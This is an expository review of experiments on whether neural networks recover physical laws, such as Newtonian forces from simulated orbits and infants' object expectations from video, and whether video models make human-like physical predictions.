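Ten million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets, provided about 20 billion tokens, the units of data that the network reads. A transformer with 109 million adjustable connections learned to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. Its R², the share of the variation in true positions that its predictions account for, was above 0.9999. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets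 had stayed still.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the recorded positions. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and gave its predictions to a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law says that the force depends on the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance between them, r:

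F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

For one sample of solar systems, the program returned

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

and for another

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none of them made physical sense.

As a check, the researchers gave a very simple learner the true masses, relative positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar cases with known forces. The same program then found Newton's law in all five samples, so neither the small number of known forces nor the program caused the earlier failure.

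The five formulas are evidence that the network had no single law of force, but they give little information about what it had instead. A program like this always returns some formula, and if the predictions follow no simple rule, the formula will depend on which data happened to be sampled. Getting five formulas therefore doesn't show that the network contained five theories.

The size of a force might also be hard to predict from positions, because you can't tell a planet's mass from its path. A heavy planet and a light one follow the same path around a much heavier sun, although the force on the heavy one is greater. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. For our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that mass made no difference. The network failed both times. It also failed when they trained it on pairs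 of bodies with similar masses, where each body's pull visibly moves the other.

A small version of the test was run on three language models from 2025, all since superseded: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the path of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that these were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The models' training text surely included Newton's law many times, so the difficulty was in recognising that it applied.

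### Was the law in the data?

A network cannot be blamed for missing a law that its data do not determine. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give a simple example. Suppose an object circles a fixed centre at a distance of 1. Under gravity, the pull weakens with the square of the distance. Under a spring-like force, it grows in proportion to the distance:

gravity: pull = 1/r²

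spring: pull = r

At a distance of 1, the two pulls are equal and produce the same circular orbit, so even perfect data about this orbit can't show which law is at work. Releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 makes the difference obvious, because gravity then pulls with a strength of 1/4 and the spring with a strength of 2. After 0.4 units of time, the object has fallen about 0.02 under gravity and 0.16 under the spring.

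Vafa and colleagues' data avoided this problem by ruling out a spring-like force. Many of their simulated orbits were ellipses with the sun at one focus, whereas a spring-like force produces ellipses with the sun at the centre. A spring-like force would also make every planet in a system take the same time to orbit, but under gravity the outer planets take longer.

But the way the researchers recorded the orbits did make forces hard to find. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.0143 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). A force changes a planet's movement from one interval to the next. For the Earth, observed weekly, that change is about 0.0145 units, or roughly one bin. For Neptune it is about 1/900 of a bin, so three successive positions would reveal almost nothing about the force.

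Half of the simulations recorded positions only every six months. At that rate, the Earth would appear on alternate sides of the Sun. Its next position would be easy to predict from the last few, but the shape of its orbit and the force on it would be hard to see. The training task thus favored relying on long histories and repeating patterns much more than working out forces.

### From ellipses to forces

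Liu and colleagues set out to explain the failure and fix it. They identified three obstacles and removed them one at a time.

The first was the bins, which the network treats as separate symbols. Their internal representations are initially random, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from its training data which bins are next to each other. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had only partly done so. A probe could recover the bins' true order with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points in the network's internal map. Inaccurate positions make it hard for a network to compute the distance between objects, let alone a force that depends on that distance.

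Using fewer bins helps. In a simplified problem with a single coordinate, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the internal map followed the rule

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. The simpler remedy is to abandon bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

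This exposed the second obstacle: small errors build up when a network predicts a whole orbit, because it has to treat its own predictions as observations. With ordinary numbers, the errors can grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Bins limit this build-up by forcing each prediction onto one of a fixed set of values. Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better.

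Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With moderate noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate orbits than bins, regardless of the amount of training data.

The network now predicted well and had an accurate map, but it still did not represent forces precisely. Probes instead found the quantities that describe an ellipse, such as its length, width and orientation. The network had apparently learned something like Kepler's method, working out the ellipse from past positions and then continuing along it.

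The third obstacle was the network's long memory. In Newton's physics, the recent past is enough. If the interval between observations is short, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (interval)²

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last adds the effect of gravity. Liu and colleagues therefore restricted the network to the two latest positions. The table shows how well probes could read each kind of quantity from networks with long and short memories.

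| Positions the network can use | Ellipse (R²) | Force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The length of the memory explains why one network represented ellipses and the other forces. Intermediate lengths gave intermediate results. Newton's laws generated the data for both networks, so the difference cannot come from the world or the data.

The network with the long memory had not learned about Newtonian forces, yet it predicted orbits better than the network that had, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. This is a difficulty for the view that better models converge on the structure of the world, at least if "structure" means the laws behind events and not just the regularities they produce.

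The claim that the networks represented forces needs some caution. In these simulations the sun always had the same mass and sat at the centre of the map, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Because the force always pointed towards the sun, a probe could partly predict it from the position alone. That may be why forces scored as high as 0.9 in the long-memory network. Liu and colleagues also did not alter the activity that represented the force to see whether the predicted orbit changed. Still, a network with only two positions has to calculate something very close to the acceleration, so it would be surprising if it did not use it.

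The choice of probes may also make the networks look more like human scientists than they are. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can probe only for quantities they have already thought of. They looked for Kepler's and Newton's quantities and found both, but they would have missed any that no astronomer had named. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a similar success with a network trained on the positions and velocities of simulated planets. The network's internal activity reproduced Kepler's rule that an orbit's frequency falls with the 1.5th power of its size, with a fitted power of 1.4991. But these researchers had also chosen to test a known law, which describes the timing of orbits but not the forces.

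Whether these experiments count against the task explanation depends on how one classifies the memory limit. The limit is a feature of the architecture, and Liu and colleagues treat it as an inductive bias, but it also changes the task, because predicting from two positions is a different problem from predicting from a hundred. If the limit is classified as part of the task, the result supports the idea that networks learn what their tasks require. A network given two positions has to calculate the acceleration to predict well, while one given a hundred can predict well in more than one way, and its learning method helps determine which way it learns.

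The switch from bins to ordinary numbers is easier to classify as a change of method, since both describe the same positions. It gave the network an accurate map but was not enough to produce forces. Liu and colleagues also simplified the data, using a single planet and between about 11 and 89 observations per orbit. Some observations in the original data were six months apart, so it is uncertain whether a short memory would have worked there.

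### Asking more about the same orbits

A defender of convergence could object that all these orbit networks were trained on only one task. Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge when they are trained on many tasks, and Park's networks converged with two. The defender could argue that a network also trained to answer other questions about planets might have learned to use forces even without a limit on its memory.

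Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a partial test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the 7,000 bins and a transformer of about the same size, but trained it on far fewer orbits, each with a single planet. One version was trained to predict positions and also to report the planet's angular momentum, which measures its rotation around the star and stays constant throughout an orbit.

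Training the network to also answer a question about angular momentum improved its forecasts in all five training runs, cutting the average squared error from 0.86 to 0.14. The network did not use these answers to make its forecasts, so learning to give them must have changed how it predicted positions. Asking instead for a quantity that varies along the orbit raised the average error, although it led to a lower error than angular momentum did in two of the five runs.

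When Christou and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on a few known forces, however, training on angular momentum had mixed effects. The best results came from a network with two other changes. It received each planet's position relative to its star, and it had to learn how its own internal activity would change as the planet moved.

This network averaged 0.54 across 16 test orbits, compared with 0.34 for the unmodified one, on a scale where 1 means that every predicted force points in exactly the right direction. These scores correspond to errors of roughly 57 and 70 degrees. The result comes from a single training run, and the network is still far from Newton's law. A different network, with a built-in component for calculating how bodies move relative to each other, made the most accurate forecasts under ordinary conditions.

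## Do models trained on everyday video acquire infants' expectations about objects?

The orbit networks learned only from coordinates. By six months, infants have seen cups, blankets and faces, and they expect a moving object to follow a path without gaps. Some psychologists attribute this expectation to innate core knowledge. If a network can learn it from ordinary video, innate knowledge is not its only possible source. Infants may not learn it that way, however.

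Early models had some knowledge of objects built in. PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues published in 2022, learned physical expectations from video, but Xu and Cai note that it represented scenes in terms of objects. Its designers had already settled where one thing ends and the next begins, which is one of the questions an infant faces. V-JEPA starts from plain video frames, without that built-in division into objects.

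### Learning without built-in objects

V-JEPA trains on clips of about three seconds with large blocks hidden. It predicts representations of the hidden blocks rather than their pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the exact flicker of leaves. The model could make this task trivial by giving every clip the same representation. To guard against this, a slowly updated copy of the network supplies the targets.

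Garrido and colleagues tested the largest version on three collections of paired clips, with one clip in each pair showing an impossible event. It identified the impossible clip 98 per cent of the time on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. Guessing would score 50 per cent. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer questions about videos in words.

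The drop from 98 to 62 per cent is partly due to differences between the tests. IntPhys uses simulated clips that match pixel for pixel until the impossible event. InfLevel uses real footage, and its tests for two of its three principles depend on something shown earlier, such as whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA takes in only three or four seconds at a time, so when an object drops into the cup, the model no longer has the footage showing whether the cup has a bottom.

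A smaller V-JEPA, which the researchers trained five times on tutorial videos, did much better on some principles than others. These are its average scores, in per cent, next to those of untrained networks:

| Principle | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported objects fall off a surface | GRASP | 98 | 58 |
| Objects move without gaps | IntPhys | 86 | 51 |
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 86 | 51 |
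| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 75 | 55 |
| Objects do not change direction by themselves | GRASP | 62 | 54 |

V-JEPA was not reliably better than an untrained network on collisions, solidity or constancy of colour. According to the core knowledge thesis, the principles that infants start with include continuity and solidity. Of these two, V-JEPA showed reliable signs only of continuity.

Garrido and colleagues suggest several reasons. Collisions may be too rare in the training videos, which would be an effect of the task distribution. The learning method could also be at fault, because V-JEPA sees only about five frames a second. A ball rolling at 1 metre per second moves 19 centimetres from one frame to the next, so the moment of contact often falls between two frames.

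### Which videos worked

Garrido and colleagues also trained V-JEPA separately on each of three video collections and tested it on IntPhys.

| Collection | Typical content | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | One short motion, such as throwing something | About 200,000 clips of a few seconds | Almost at chance |
| Kinetics 710 | Activities, such as playing basketball | About 650,000 clips of 10 seconds | Above chance |
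| HowTo100M | Tutorials, such as cooking | About 1.2 million videos of 6½ minutes | Best |

V-JEPA learned the least about moving objects from the video collection that concentrates on them. Size is an obvious possible explanation, because the tutorials total 15 years of video and the other two collections together total three months.

But when the researchers cut the tutorials to 128 hours, V-JEPA still scored above 70 per cent on every principle in IntPhys. They kept the amount of training fixed, which meant the network saw each hour about 2,000 times. If the motion clips last three or four seconds each, they total roughly 170 to 220 hours, so they must have failed for some reason other than their total length.

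Another comparison hints at the reason. The researchers reduced the tutorial collection in two ways. They kept either fewer videos, which meant fewer kitchens and workshops, or only the middle of every video, which meant less variety of movement in each one. V-JEPA generally did better with fewer whole videos. It still did well with 2 per cent of every video, about eight seconds of each, so the shortness of the motion clips alone does not explain their failure either.

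This gives some support to the view that a child's experience is enough, since a child sees a few rooms for a very long time. But the prediction task may not have to resemble a person's. Hiding the end of each clip, so that the network had to predict the future, made V-JEPA slightly worse at IntPhys than hiding blocks throughout the clip. Hiding small patches at random lowered its score by only about five points.

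### A harder test

V-JEPA had nearly solved IntPhys, so Meta's researchers built a harder version, IntPhys 2, in which each scene comes as four clips. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that has a brick in the way in some clips but not in others. The ball either rolls straight on, which is possible only without the brick, or swerves, which is possible only with it. A model therefore cannot succeed by preferring one kind of motion. The scenes look realistic, each hides something for a while, and in many the camera moves.

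*IntPhys 2* reports these percentage scores from August 2025. The last column covers clips whose answers the researchers have not released.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 | IntPhys 2, unreleased answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 53.8 | 53.2 |
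| Cosmos-Predict1 4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o are long out of date. For most models, the researchers tried about a dozen settings and kept the best result. They also compared the video predictors' prediction errors on matching clips, while people had the harder task of judging each clip alone. The real gap between people and models may therefore be even wider than the reported one.

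V-JEPA's fall from 98 to 54 per cent shows that its expectations are fragile, but it doesn't invalidate the 98 per cent score. A model with a short memory will struggle when objects disappear for a long time, whatever it expects of them. IntPhys is also closer to what psychologists show infants, which is usually a plain stage with one or two objects, and the 96 per cent human score didn't come from infants.

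### Video from children's heads

None of the three video collections that Garrido and colleagues used resembles what a baby sees. Su and colleagues therefore trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They compared it with three other models on IntPhys 2.

| Model | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
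| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 0.50 |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam, 472 hours | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video, over 1.7 million hours | 0.52 |
| V-JEPA | Tutorials, 128 hours | 0.54 |

Su and colleagues conclude that video like a child's is not enough for current architectures to learn intuitive physics. Their result does show that training on such video is not an easy way to pass IntPhys 2. But it is very weak evidence about how kinds of video compare, because every model scored close to chance. The main set of IntPhys 2 has 506 pairs, so a guessing model's score would typically vary by about 0.02 either way. The choice of settings matters more than that, since V-JEPA 2 scored 0.52 here and 0.575 in Meta's own test. Training on 1.7 million hours of video led to a score of only 0.52, so a score of 0.50 is little evidence against SAYCam.

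The models also had very different amounts of training. Xu and Cai calculate from the released SAYCam model that it saw about 467,000 clips. Garrido and colleagues' settings, 90,000 training rounds of 3,072 clips each, imply that the 128-hour tutorial model saw about 276 million, nearly 600 times as many.

Xu and Cai trained a V-JEPA on BabyView, a newer collection of 868 hours of head-camera video from young children. Their model scored near 50 per cent on Physical Concepts, the test set that accompanied PLATO, and only in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys, where a good model can score much higher. The model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 70 per cent or more on IntPhys, but Xu and Cai's model, too, had only about a hundredth as much training.

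Some of the better scores also fall when the measurement changes. The SAYCam model scored about 80 per cent on continuity in Physical Concepts, but 54 per cent when Xu and Cai measured surprise only where the impossible event was visible. A V-JEPA model trained on about two million internet videos rose from 68 to 73 per cent with the same change.

### One frame and a few patches

A network trained with a different method learned much more from BabyView. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pairs of frames less than half a second apart. The network is given the whole first frame but only 10 per cent of the second, in small patches scattered at random, and has to predict the missing pixels.

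The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the patches mainly have to show what has moved. If one patch shows that part of a mug's handle has shifted left, the network has to shift the whole mug and leave the table where it is to fill in the rest. It does best if it has learned which parts of a scene move together.

Researchers can then probe the network by editing its input. To find the edges of the mug, they move one patch of it, have the network predict the rest of the frame, and check which pixels move with the patch. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results. "Zero-shot" means that the network gets no labelled examples of the task, although researchers still have to write a procedure for each task.

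To test physical expectations, Aw and colleagues used 100 pairs of pictures of a hand and one or two objects on a table. The network received the first picture and a patch showing where the hand would be in the second. It also received a few unchanged patches at the border, to signal that the camera had not moved. It then had to predict the second picture. The pairs covered five situations:

- an object moves as a whole when a hand moves part of it
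- an object falls when its support is taken away
- an object on top of another moves when the lower one does
- a pushed object pushes another
- an object stays put when something that is not touching it moves

The network trained on BabyView came close to 100 per cent in most of these. So did a version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child. Another version did about as well after seeing that child's recordings only once, in order of the child's age, with some shuffling within each day or shorter period. V-JEPA 2 also came close to 100 per cent after its usual training on internet video, but a V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView did not.

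Poor training is less likely to explain that last failure than the earlier ones, because Aw and colleagues checked that their BabyView-trained V-JEPA 2 had learned something useful. A simple probe could use the model's activity to sort videos into 400 kinds of action with 54 per cent accuracy.

However, the test is easy. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second picture than to the first, so a network that moved a pushed cup 6 centimetres instead of 10 would usually pass. The rule "whatever touches a moving thing moves with it" would give the right answer in most of the situations. Weight also hardly matters, since the hand moves the object whether it is heavy or light.

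The most important omission from the tests is object permanence. None of them requires the network to keep track of a hidden object, and a network that is given only two frames could not do so anyway. Aw and colleagues left permanence out on purpose, because a model can fail such a test through poor memory alone. That is a fair reason, but object permanence is among infants' best-known expectations. The Zero-shot World Model shows that a network can learn from a child's video how visible things move together over a fraction of a second, but it is still unknown whether a network can learn infants' other expectations this way.

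### 30,000 hours of hands

Head-camera video might teach more if there were far more of it. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) had recordings from about 14,000 people doing manual tasks in homes, bakeries, farms and repair shops. They trained versions of Cosmos 3, an NVIDIA video generator already trained on other video, on between 300 and 30,000 hours of these recordings.

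The generator receives one frame, a description of the activity and a record of how the wearer's body will move. It produces the next 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds. Dong and colleagues then measured how well the hands and the handled objects overlapped with the real ones:

overlap = area covered by both / area covered by either

A perfect match scores 1, but tracking errors reduce the highest achievable score to about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects. In the main version, the researchers also drew the wearer's moving skeleton onto the input, which brought the hand score close to its limit of about 0.80 with little data. The object score rose only from about 0.44 with 300 hours to 0.53 with 30,000 hours, and its fitted curve levels off at 0.565.

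If the generator drew a square object in the right shape but too far to one side, a score of 0.80 would mean the object was out of place by a ninth of its width, and a score of 0.53 by nearly a third. In one example, the generator put the hands almost exactly where they belonged but drew the paper they were folding in the wrong shape throughout.

A model four times as large raised the projected limit for objects by only 0.034. Changing the training objective improved the object score without a larger model or more video. The generator learns by removing noise from video and can often restore an object by copying from nearby pixels. Dong and colleagues added extra noise around the places where hands were moving things, so that copying no longer worked, and gave errors there more weight. With 10,000 hours of video, this raised the object score from 0.513 to 0.532, while tripling the video without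 the change raised it only to 0.527. Adding the noise in random places instead had almost no effect.

The study measures accuracy, not resemblance to people. A person asked to draw the folded paper 1.6 seconds later might not do well either, because a single frame does not show how stiff the paper is and the hand often hides the point of contact. The study did not test people on this task. Larger amounts of video also came with more training, so the curve shows their combined effect.

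### How much is due to the method?

Aw and colleagues' other tests come closest to separating the effect of the video from that of the training method. These tests measure how well networks track points from one frame to another and judge which of two points is further away. For the comparison below, they used the same procedure for every network, matching each patch in one picture to the patch in the other with the most similar representation.

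| Method | Training video | Tracking (0 to 1) | Depth (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot World Model | BabyView | 0.53 | 87 |
| Zero-shot World Model | 7,000 hours of mixed video | 0.46 | 74 |
| V-JEPA 2 | BabyView | 0.22 | 68 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Its usual video | 0.29 | 47 |

Changing the method affects tracking much more than changing the video does. The two effects are closer for depth, where changing the method changes the score by 19 or 27 points and changing the video changes it by 13 or 21. Children's video gave the better depth score with both methods, although a larger version of the Zero-shot World Model did better with the mixed video. The Zero-shot World Model's advantage in tracking may come partly from its smaller patches, which are half as wide as V-JEPA 2's. These tests also measure how well a model can tell where things are, rather than how well it can predict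 what they will do next.

V-JEPA 2 passed the physical test with the hand when trained on internet video but failed it when trained on BabyView. The choice of video made little difference to the Zero-shot World Model. The effect of the training data therefore depends on the method, because one method can learn from video on which another fails.

The Zero-shot World Model has this advantage even though it predicts pixels, whereas Garrido and colleagues' results had made predicting representations look decisive. Aw and colleagues also trained a version on the same total amount of each pair of frames, but divided it equally between the two. That version did much worse, so showing the model one whole frame and almost none of the other helped.

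Surprise scores may also understate what a pixel predictor has learned. When Punzo and colleagues used their more powerful probe on V-JEPA, VideoMAE and the video generator LTX-Video, no method scored highest on every test. VideoMAE had the best score on IntPhys 2, at 74 per cent. In that test, a probe had to rate both possible clips in a scene above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. On a second set of matched videos, V-JEPA scored 95 per cent, VideoMAE 92 and LTX-Video 83.

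These figures are not comparable with the surprise scores, because the probes learned from labelled examples. The IntPhys 2 result also comes from only 51 scenes, and the models were trained on different videos. For one version of V-JEPA, shuffling the frames did not change the IntPhys 2 score, so that probe was not relying on the order of events. Still, VideoMAE's activity clearly contains information that does not show up in its prediction errors. An error summed over every pixel mostly reflects texture and light, and may barely change when a ball vanishes.

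Video from a camera on a child's head makes only a network's input human-like. The Zero-shot World Model's objective and Dong and colleagues' extra noise both push a network to learn what moves and what moves with it, which people also need to know. These changes could therefore count as either better learning methods or more human-like tasks, and the experiments do not support one description over the other.

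Garrido and colleagues suspect that networks also need to act, as do Su and colleagues. Dong and colleagues' generator had a full record of the wearer's movements and still predicted objects poorly, so adding actions to the data is not enough by itself, though a record of someone else's actions is a poor substitute for letting the network choose its own.

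## Do video models make the same physical predictions and mistakes as people?

A video model can predict physical events as accurately as people do but make mistakes on different events. Many tests compare video models' predictions only with the correct answers. Physion, a collection of simulated videos from 2021, also includes answers from about 100 people for every test clip, so researchers can compare the models' mistakes with people's.

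### Will the two objects touch?

In each Physion clip, objects topple, roll, fall or collide for about a second and a half before the video stops. The viewer then judges whether a red object will touch a yellow one.

Early results suggested that models would become more like people as they improved. *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation* (Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues, 2023) compared 41 models with people on Physion. The more accurate a model was, the more closely its answers followed people's, with a correlation of 0.87. But the most accurate models were right only 61 to 63 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for people.

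By 2026, V-JEPA 2 had almost caught up with people in accuracy. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li and colleagues tested it on all 1,200 test clips. It was right 73.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.2 per cent for people. The researchers kept the network frozen and trained eight probes on about 8,000 other clips to read an answer from its activity. Each probe started from a different random point, which gave them a group of model runs to compare with the group of people.

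Agreement in majority yes/no answers, measured with kappa, was 0.91 between two halves of the human group, 0.80 between two halves of the group of probes, and 0.48 between the probes and the people.

The first two figures are higher than they would be for individuals. A majority vote of 50 people hides most of their differences, so 0.91 does not measure how well one person's answers match another's. The eight probes all read the same network, so they were certain to agree substantially. Even so, a second group of people would match the first far better than V-JEPA 2 does.

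V-JEPA 2 shares some of people's mistakes. Its majority answer matched theirs on 73.6 per cent of clips, which corresponds to an error consistency of roughly 0.3, a typical value for image-recognition networks. The error consistency is a rough estimate because a majority answer can be more accurate than the individual answers behind it.

The model and the people did well on different kinds of scenes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and includes DINOv2, a network that learned from still images and processes each frame separately.

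| Scene | V-JEPA 2 | DINOv2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Containers | 80.8 | 72.2 | 76.0 |
| Towers | 80.3 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| Collisions | 83.8 | 70.6 | 80.3 |
| Dropped objects | 69.7 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Cloth | 60.9 | 61.1 | 67.7 |
| Dominoes | 58.2 | 57.5 | 68.7 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9 | 74.6 | 87.7 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the models rely on visible cues such as the layout of the scene, while people imagine what will happen next. In the few clips where the target was already being touched when the video stopped, V-JEPA 2's predictions differed from people's only 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 26.8 per cent in the rest. Information about the visible part of a clip did not help the researchers predict where the two would differ, but information about the unseen part, such as when contact occurred, helped somewhat.

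This evidence is correlational, and the test's design ties facts about the unseen part to the right answer. The results for linked objects also don't fit the explanation well. If V-JEPA 2 did well there by using the layout, DINOv2 should have done well too, but it scored 15 points lower. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from the gap on rolling and sliding, because some of those clips depend on how the computer drew a ledge.

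The most revealing clips are those that fewer than half of the raters judged correctly. People averaged 30.7 per cent on these clips, well below chance, so something must have misled them in the same direction. V-JEPA 2 scored 50.4 per cent. It would have scored about 31 per cent if it shared people's mistakes, and about 73 per cent if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. The clips were hard for the model too, but it did not consistently make the human error.

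Li and colleagues trained the probes on correct answers, so the probes may have corrected some folk-like errors in the network's activity, which would make the model's answers resemble people's less. The study also cannot separate the effects of V-JEPA 2's training videos, objective and architecture.

### Inside the networks

If people simulate physical events and video models use rules of thumb, the difference might show in a model's internal activity. A simulation would use the same quantities, such as each object's position and velocity, to answer every question about a scene, while rules of thumb could use different information for different questions.

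Joseph and colleagues looked for such shared quantities in V-JEPA 2. The probes for direction and for impossible events both begin to work about a third of the way through the model. The change is sudden, and accuracy on impossible events jumps from about 50 per cent to between 85 and 95 per cent. Probes for an object's speed work much earlier.

The patterns of activity for impossible events and for direction were nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated. They overlapped by 7 to 13 per cent, about the same as two random patterns of that size would (6 to 13 per cent). Direction was also spread across many components of the network, so changing the direction that a probe read required altering dozens of them at once. Altering one had almost no effect.

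Separate representations for separate tasks fit the rules-of-thumb account. But the impossible events in Joseph and colleagues' test included objects that vanished and cubes that turned into cones, and even a physics engine might not use a cube's direction of motion to detect that it had become a cone. The researchers also studied the part of V-JEPA 2 that represents video, whereas a simulation would more naturally take place in the part that predicts what is missing.

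The distributed encoding of direction is even weaker evidence that video models differ from people. Joseph and colleagues point out that the visual cortex of primates encodes direction in a similar way, with many neurons that each respond most to a different direction. If a distributed code ruled out simulation, it would rule it out in brains too. In the pendulum experiment, people also seemed to use different methods for catching a ball and for drawing its path, so having separate representations for separate tasks might even make the models similar to people.

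Nayebi and colleagues compared networks directly with monkeys' brains. The monkeys played a video game like Pong, in which the ball passed behind a screen before reaching the paddle. The researchers took networks already trained to represent pictures or video, and trained a small second network to predict how that representation would change. They tested how well the second network's activity predicted the activity of neurons in the monkeys' frontal cortex while the ball was out of sight.

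Two networks trained on first-person video, VC-1 and R3M, scored highest, at 46 to 49 per cent. Networks trained on still images scored at most 30 per cent. This fits the human-task hypothesis, but first-person video was not enough. A third network, VIP, had the same architecture as R3M and also learned from the Ego4D collection of first-person video, but it had a different training objective and scored only 7 to 18 per cent.

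The match probably arises because the network and the monkey both keep track of the hidden ball. The ball's true position, fed in directly, predicted the neurons' activity with a score of 51 per cent, so a network that tracks the ball correctly will look fairly similar to a monkey that does the same. The comparison therefore shows little about whether they would make the same mistakes.

### One future for two different scenes

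V-JEPA 2 predicts representations, whereas a video generator produces its predictions as video. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, tested 11 generators on pairs of almost identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box 20 centimetres wide sits at the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in the first picture, so the box will stay, and 2.9 centimetres past the edge in the second, so it will fall.

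The test used 300 pairs of pictures, half simulated and half realistic, though most of the realistic ones were edited photographs or synthetic stills. The generator received one picture at a time, with a description naming both possible outcomes, and continued it as a video. Two vision-language models, which take in pictures or video and answer in words, then judged which outcome the video showed. A pair counted as solved only if both videos showed the correct outcome.

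The best generator, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3 per cent of the realistic pairs and 5.3 per cent of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3. Guessing would solve 25 per cent, because each of the two guesses has a one in two chance of being right:

½ × ½ = ¼

A model can score below that if it tends to show the same outcome for both pictures, since one of the two videos must then be wrong. Suppose a model does this for a fraction s of the pairs, and for the rest shows opposite outcomes but picks at random which goes with which picture. It will solve

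(1 − s) / 2

of the pairs. Where the judges could clearly read both videos, the generators showed the same outcome in 89 per cent of simulated pairs, which would give a score of about 5 per cent. Unclear videos also counted as wrong, which lowered the scores further.

Adding up the results for all 11 generators shows a large difference between the two kinds of picture:

| Result | Realistic pairs | Simulated pairs |
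|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes right | 307 | 60 |
| Same outcome for both pictures | 912 | 857 |
| Both outcomes wrong | 55 | 42 |
| Video unclear, or judges disagreed | 376 | 691 |

When the generators showed different outcomes for a realistic pair, they were right 307 times and wrong 55 times. They must therefore have picked up relevant information from the pictures, even though it usually didn't affect the outcomes they showed. Luo and colleagues suggest that familiar sights help, such as a cup visibly hanging over the edge of a table. With simulated pairs, the generators did little better than chance.

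A model might show opposite outcomes for a pair because it responds to any change in the picture, rather than to the edge of the desk. As a control, Luo and colleagues also moved objects by the same distance without crossing the point where the outcome changes, though only in simulated scenes. All 11 generators changed their predictions about as often for these moves as for moves that crossed that point. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model, changed its answer on 61 per cent of the moves that crossed it and 15 per cent of those that did not. The accompanying text was the same for every position, so Gemini must have used the picture.

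In a third test, the object moved across the boundary in 30 small steps. The generators' predictions hardly changed from the first step to the last. Two vision-language models' answers changed gradually, and most of their errors were close to the boundary.

A gradual change is not evidence of simulation, even though we would expect one from a person running a noisy mental simulation. Another program wrote code to measure the picture precisely and made only three mistakes in 480 positions without a physics engine. When a similar program did run a physics engine, its answer changed in only 4 of 761 cases. So a simple rule about overhang, combined with imprecise measurement, would produce the same gradual curve. Luo and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how steep a human curve would be.

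The generators did far better when the description included the outcome. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 then solved 73.7 per cent of the pairs, although only one judge scored this version. It can evidently draw a box falling or staying put much more reliably than it can predict which will happen. The training task might be partly responsible. A generator learns to make videos that match descriptions. If those descriptions often include how an event ends, the generator has less need to predict the ending from the picture than a person does, since people are rarely told the ending in advance.

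### The missing test for folk errors

None of these experiments tests a known folk error. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether video models make impetus-like mistakes about a ball leaving a curved tube or one dropped by a moving carrier. Such a test would be the most direct check of the human-task hypothesis for folk physics.

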